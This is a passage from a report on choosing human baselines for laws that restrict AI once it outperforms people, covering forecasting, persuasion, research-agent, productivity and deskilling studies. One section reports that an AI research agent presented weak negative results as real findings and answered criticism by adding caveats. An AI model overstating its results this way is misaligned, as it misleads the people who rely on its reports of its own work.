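The same eight teams therefore produced human baselines from 19% to 52%, depending on how the analyst used their answers. In a criminal trial, each side's expert witness could defend a different figure from that range.

AI has since improved enough that the range may no longer matter for this test. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from FrontierMath's hardest tier. The MIT competition used no problems from that tier, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But a model that solves nearly all the harder problems would very probably beat all eight teams combined on the easier ones.

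### A perfect score at the olympiad

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, 7 of the 666 contestants had perfect scores, and two companies claimed that their AI systems did too. If the claims are right, each system outscored 659 contestants, nearly 99% of them, and tied with the other seven. The result would therefore count against a developer only if the law covered ties.

An olympiad gold medallist is also the wrong baseline if a court has to compare a machine with the best human at mathematics. Contestants are very talented school students selected by their countries, and anyone enrolled at a university is ineligible. The best mathematicians alive are mostly professionals, who have no comparable contest.

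### Forecasters alone and together

Metaculus, a forecasting website, held two contests in the summer of 2026 that used different human baselines. In one, the Metaculus Cup, hundreds of entrants estimated the chances of events such as new restrictions on data centres. An AI won the cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it.

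Rankings in the cup can change quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard on 20 August, when bots were first, fourth and fifth. About two weeks later, they were first, second and fifth. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks it is close.

The other contest compared AI with ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records of accuracy. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' combined forecasts beat those of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the Pros' probability for the actual outcome to the bots'. If the Pros gave that outcome a 60% chance, a gap of 0.26 means the bots gave it about 59.8%. In the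 second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03, equivalent to 60% against 49%.

The summer gap was too small to show that the Pros were better. If the two teams had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, though, four of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the same season, an AI beat every human entrant in an open competition. The two contests used different questions, which may explain part of the difference in results, but the skill of the human competitors also explains part of it.

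The result also depended on which bots were on the team. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the ten best, losing to the Pros by 12.08 points. If a law tests many AI systems or copies together, the way the regulator combines their answers can lower their score, just as it can lower a human team's.

An AI could win the cup by beating every entrant individually and still do worse than their combined forecast, because combining forecasts cancels out some of the individual errors. Metaculus's aggregate has ranked in the top ten of its site-wide leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, ahead of nearly all the people whose forecasts go into it. The crowd is therefore a much higher baseline than the typical forecaster, although the best individuals may still beat it. If a statute set the baseline as "human forecasters", a court would have to choose between the typical forecaster,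 the best entrant and the crowd.

ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI with the median forecast of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from that median, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On questions taken from prediction markets, the leading system ranked above the superforecaster median.

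But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty and warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' objections to this fixed baseline and argues that each layer of adjustment adds uncertainty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

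The two comparisons also differ on tools. Hindustan Times reports that human forecasters already use AI for research, so the cup's winner probably beat some AI-assisted humans.

### Persuasion: every baseline gives the same answer

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against five groups of people. Each persuader tried to change the minds of members of the British public about a policy through text conversations. The researchers measured how far the listeners' agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

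| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited adults | 132 | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

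The AI's own score varied a little between rounds, so the last two columns don't always add up to the same total. The debaters chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. For the final round, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI.

On this task, the AI would meet a definition that only required it to "exceed" people, whether the legislature chose the ordinary adult, the professional or the champion as the baseline. It might not meet a definition that required a margin. The AI Futures Project's margin, for example, is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the randomly recruited adults stand in for the median professional, the coached debaters led by 5 points, so the AI would need a lead of 10 points, but its lead was 4.1.

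Limiting the AI's reply length and speed also changes the result. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is probably because persuasion depended heavily on how many factual claims a person heard, and the limits cut the AI from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12.

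Nobody tested a team of debaters. If persuasiveness depends mainly on the number of claims, five people who shared the research and typing might match the AI, so a group baseline could give a different answer. The results also apply only to text conversations between strangers. A politician speaking to a crowd, or a doctor advising a patient she has known for years, might do better than any of these persuaders.

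### Research that experts rejected

AI can look much weaker when experts judge a whole project instead of marking answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days per paper, $3,000 of model use and web access. It had to produce work good enough for a leading AI conference, and the people who wrote the original papers graded the results.

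The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When reviewers criticised the work, the agent tended to add caveats instead of changing direction. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

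An ordinary adult could hardly have started either project, so the agent would easily pass an ordinary-human baseline for this task. It failed against the researchers who spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which AI agents have beaten human experts on narrower research tasks with a measurable target, such as speeding up the training of a small model. A regulator that tested only automatically marked tasks could therefore conclude that AI had surpassed AI researchers, even though the researchers were still rejecting its papers.

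The study has limits as evidence for a legal baseline. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Companies have since released stronger models. Most importantly, nobody gave a human team the same six days, and human researchers might also have produced a poor paper. However, the agent stopped early and left more than half of its $3,000 unspent, so lack of time was probably not its main problem.

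Blind conference review would be no better as a legal test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer could also submit 100 AI-written papers and announce only the few that were accepted.

### The results side by side

The table shows where each AI system stood against each kind of baseline. "No data" means that the test did not include such people.

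| AI result | Average person | Expert | Top performer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (GPT-6 Astra) | Ahead | No data | No data | Behind, if any correct answer counts |
| FrontierMath competition (o4-mini-medium) | No data | No data | No data | Ahead of the average team, behind the best team and all teams combined |
| 2026 olympiad (two companies' claims) | No data | Ahead of 659 of 666 contestants | Tied with seven contestants | No data |
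| Forecasting, summer 2026 (best bots) | No data | Ahead of every cup entrant and six of ten Pros | Behind four Pros | Level with the Pro team |
| Persuasion (several models) | Ahead | Ahead | Ahead, but level at human speed | No data |
| AI research (Opus 4.8) | No data | No data | No data | Below the original authors' standard |

No test has a score in every column, and only two include the median adult. The tests also involve different AI systems from different years, so the rows can't be combined to judge any one system. A ban that applied only to machines that beat people at "most" tasks would need a full row of human scores for each of perhaps 100 tasks, all measured under the same rules.

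### How the human scores were made

The people in these tests worked under very different conditions.

| Test | Pay | Time | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | $115–150 per session, plus $5 per solved puzzle | 90-minute session | A simple puzzle interface |
| FrontierMath competition | $150 each, or a prize of $400–1,000 for the top three teams | 4.5 hours for 23 problems | Internet and programming, but no generative AI |
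| Olympiad | None | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Pens, rulers and compasses |
| Metaculus Cup | A share of $5,000 | About four months | Ordinary research, with AI in some cases |
| Persuasion | £12–140 an hour, plus bonuses for most groups | Typically 14 minutes per conversation | Own knowledge and preparation, with pasting disabled |

Any of these conditions could lower a human score. Epoch AI's $150 comes to about $33 an hour, which is little for someone with a doctorate in algebraic geometry. The people in its competition also ran short of time. Survey respondents had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the AI took between 5 and 20 minutes on each. Epoch AI thought people would have done substantially better with more time. In the persuasion study, the ban on pasting kept out AI-written text, but it also stopped people from using answers they had prepared.

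A 2025 workshop paper by Wei and colleagues is titled *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, sets out what that transparency would involve. Under the standard, a developer should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them and any important differences between their test and the machine's. It should also explain why if the human score isn't an average or uses a different measure from the machine's. A statute could copy this list almost unchanged and make a human score inadmissible unless the developer reports this information.

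### The cost of long tasks

Human scores on short tasks are cheap to collect. At the published rates, payments to participants in ARC-AGI-2's 515 test sessions came to roughly $60,000 to $120,000. Finding skilled people takes more work. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants and 9,475 conversations to select 87 persuasive members of the public. According to Hindustan Times, a single forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. At that price, 100 forecasts would cost over $1 million.

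Measuring human baselines on long tasks can cost more than evaluators can afford. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. In the task set that METR published in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

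Any error in those estimates carries over to the result. If METR estimates that a task takes a skilled person 16 hours when it really takes eight, a model that completes the task looks twice as capable as it is. Such errors are tolerable in research that tracks a trend over several years, but a developer facing prison would demand evidence that a person actually took 16 hours.

The group baseline suggested earlier, which gives eight specialists a month and $1 million for each task, would cost $100 million for 100 tasks. That would pay for only one human attempt per task, so it wouldn't show whether another team would have done much better. A government could afford this, since the companies it regulates spend far more on their models, but it could hardly repeat it every January.

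### Which baselines can a regulator test now?

A regulator could test ordinary adults today on any task that takes minutes or hours. It would have to recruit a representative sample, choose the tasks before seeing anyone's results, and publish one way of calculating the average. ARC-AGI-2 comes close to meeting these requirements, except that its designers used the human results to choose the puzzles.

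A panel of experts is also practical for tasks of up to about a day, as the persuasion study shows. With 56 debaters, the researchers could calculate a reasonably precise average and estimate how likely a new debater was to beat the machine. A high percentile of professionals is therefore a realistic baseline. The single best human is realistic only in fields with established competitions, and even there the best people may be ineligible or tie with the machine.

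Researchers can test small teams for an afternoon, which is long enough to solve mathematics problems but not to design a drug. No test described here had a human team and a machine work on the same project for weeks under equal conditions, though only cost prevents it. No test exists for firms, states or humanity as a whole, so a law that used one of them as its baseline would have to rely on expert predictions.

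A regulator can use AI-assisted humans as a baseline if it records which tools they used, which is hard to do in an open contest like the Metaculus Cup. It can use a fixed-date baseline only for tasks on which somebody has already stored human scores. Those scores don't exist for most work, so a legislature that wants 2026 as its reference year would have to start testing people almost immediately.

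## How AI use is changing human performance

If a regulator records how well people perform in 2026, those scores will go out of date as AI changes what people can do. This baseline drift could move a ban's trigger point without anyone amending the statute. AI can improve what people produce while they use it, and it can strengthen or weaken what they can do without it. It can also distort the measurement if people hired to be tested without AI secretly use it.

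### Developers working with AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. A regulator therefore can't rely on people's own estimates of how much AI raises their performance.

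METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out that AI made no difference.

METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours unaided but only two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was prohibited. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The missing developers and tasks are likely the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than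 its estimates.

The largest increase comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software firm. The firm's chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The firm measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Across 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier figure.

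AI doesn't account for all of that increase, since the figure also includes changes that affected the whole company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate was that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so this estimate doesn't isolate AI's effect either. Two other statistical methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18% after adoption, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also call their results an upper bound for the industry, because the firm set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In its older projects, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

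Experiments that He and colleagues cite found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, while a public-sector study found no significant change. AI can raise output in some kinds of work, but the increase varies too much for a legislature to write one figure into a statute.

At the software firm, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. Better models came out during the same period, so the study can't separate their effect from the effect of practice. If practice explains part of the increase, an AI-assisted baseline would keep rising even if the law froze the list of permitted tools, because people would get better at using them. A score recorded in someone's first week with a model would then be too low.

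### Why output is not ability

A count of pull requests measures the developer and the AI together. By April 2026, about 90% of the firm's pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. A developer who submits 44 a month instead of 21 might be a better programmer than a year earlier, a worse one, or about the same.

The count doesn't measure the value of the work either. Developers could have doubled it by splitting each change in two, but He and colleagues found that the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. That is good evidence that developers weren't just gaming the target, but it doesn't show what the extra code accomplished.

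People also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests (68%, down from 89%) and commented on a smaller share (21%, down from 39%). Automated review made up much of the difference. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the code may have been as good as before. But the best reason for an AI-assisted baseline is that people with AI tools can supervise more capable machines, and at this firm people supervised each change less as output rose.

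*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption reveal far more about how people use their existing skills than about whether they are acquiring new ones. Measuring ability without AI requires testing people without it, which controlled studies can do only on a small scale, according to the paper.

### Doctors who have used AI

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill after using AI comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021, they introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more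 than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before AI arrived and 22.4% after.

A change of that size could decide a legal comparison. A program that found adenomas in 25% of similar patients would have done worse than these doctors in autumn 2021 but better a few months later.

It is less clear that AI caused the change. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have left doctors rushed or tired. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. Zhou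 (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths, and that differences between the two groups of patients probably affected the result even after statistical adjustment.

Another reason for caution is that the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. If the software helps doctors, as many trials have found, then something besides lost skill may have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI after its introduction. Alternatively, doctors may have become less attentive whether the software was on or off.

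A Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
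|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for which doctors performed the colonoscopies. Three doctors with below-average detection rates performed very few in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate change. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%.

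Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill might be temporary. A regulator could let experts work without AI for a few weeks before testing them, but they would then be in better practice than the people who actually supervise the machine. If those supervisors use AI every day, their score immediately after losing access to the AI would be more relevant.

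*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of a loss of unaided skill in only one study, from Poland. A legislature shouldn't assume from that one study that professionals' unaided skills are declining generally.

### Learning with AI

There is better evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. One group could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

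The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to notice an AI's mistakes.

The result varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. People averaged 65% or more in the three patterns where they stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations, and 39% or less in the other three. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who did well may simply have been more interested in learning.

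The experiment measured less than an hour of learning, and Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could. It doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice, or whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. The group without AI may also have known slightly more at the start, since six of its members got full marks on preliminary questions about this kind of programming, compared with three in the AI group.

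Other experiments also support the general finding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find AI improving people's immediate results while leaving their later unaided performance unchanged or worse. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning across society. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people who ask for help may be worse at puzzles to begin with.

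AI may affect ordinary learners and top performers differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who practiced in a way that the study links to AI use improved more slowly, unless they were on the rosters of elite programming competitions. The study is observational. Codeforces also doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, so users' scores may reflect help from AI. If the difference is real, an ordinary-human baseline could fall while the best-human baseline stayed the same.

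### Go players after AlphaGo

Experts can also improve by studying a machine that beats them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Shin and colleagues, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman Go program estimated how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the moves the program would have made. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

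The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, since it had no comparable group of professionals who never encountered them. Its method may also favour players who imitate AI. A player who memorises a program's opening moves will score well when a similar program rates those moves, even if the player doesn't understand why they work.

The unaided baseline rises whether players understand an AI's moves or only memorise them, because they can use a remembered move in a game without any AI present. But this is one study of one game, in which players get a clear result every time and can review each move with a program afterwards. A manager who studies an AI's advice on a merger may wait years to learn whether the advice was right.

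### Test-takers who secretly use AI

Changes in human skill are hard to measure if people who are supposed to work unaided use AI. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, used AI when paid to summarise the abstracts of research papers. The estimate was based on the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects AI-written text. It covers one task that suits AI unusually well, and it dates from the year after ChatGPT's release, so a regulator can't use it to judge how common the practice is now. Workers still have a reason to use AI, because it lets them finish more jobs and earn more.

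Professionals have reasons to cheat too. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association suspended a 13-year-old professional Go player for a year after she used AI in an online match.

Secret AI use can raise even a median score considerably. Suppose 40% of a panel use AI, and all of them outscore everyone who doesn't. The panel's median then falls at the 83rd percentile of the members who don't (50 divided by 60), so a law that refers to the median person would in practice compare the machine with someone who performs much better than the median person does without AI.

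A best-human baseline is even easier to distort, because a single expert who cheats can set it. If each of 20 experts has a 5% chance of secretly using AI, and their decisions are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. Paying experts for high scores discourages them from doing badly on purpose, but it also gives them another reason to cheat.

A regulator can prevent most AI use on short tests by having people work on its own computers in a supervised room, much as ARC-AGI-2 tested people in a conference room. It can't supervise a team that way for a month. Group baselines on long projects, which already cost the most, are therefore also the hardest to keep free of AI.

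Refusals to take the test could distort an unaided baseline in either direction. If professionals who depend on AI refuse, as in METR's second trial, the panel may consist of people who work unusually well without it, and the baseline will be too high. But the keenest AI users may also be the most productive people. At the firm He and colleagues studied, early adopters submitted far more pull requests than other developers even before they used AI. If people like them refused, the baseline would be too low.

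### How far the trigger point moves

To see how much each change could matter, suppose experts without AI score 70 and the ban applies when a machine reaches that score. The machine now scores 40 and improves by 30 points a year.

| What happens to the experts | Baseline | Ban first applies after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 12 months |
| They lose 6 points of unaided skill | 64 | About 10 months |
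| They gain 6 points of unaided skill | 76 | About 14 months |
| Two in five secretly use AI and score 80 | 74 | About 14 months |
| The law lets them use AI, and they improve by 20 points a year | 70 at first, then rising | 36 months |

Changes in unaided skill move the date of the ban by about two months, while the assisted baseline delays it by two years. If the machine improved by only 10 points a year, a six-point loss of skill would bring the ban forward by about seven months, and the machine would never catch up with the assisted experts. The lag between private and public AI affects an assisted baseline in a similar way. These numbers are invented, but the evidence so far also suggests that people's output with AI changes faster than their ability without it.

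Loss of skill could also lower an assisted baseline. People who can't find errors in code can add less to an AI's work, so better tools would raise their joint score less than one might expect. Secret use of AI matters less under an assisted baseline, unless people use a better model than the law allows.

If the baseline is fixed at a date, later changes in human skill don't affect it, but cheating in the original test does. If participants secretly used AI in a 2027 test, the baseline would be too high for as long as the law used their scores. If the regulator instead tested new people every year, the AI they secretly used would improve between tests, and the supposedly unaided baseline would gradually become a measure of how well people perform with AI.

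Pedersen and colleagues think a temporary loss of skill is possible. If the threshold can be lowered but not raised, such a loss could lower it permanently. Before lowering the threshold, the regulator should therefore retest people after they have worked without AI for some time.
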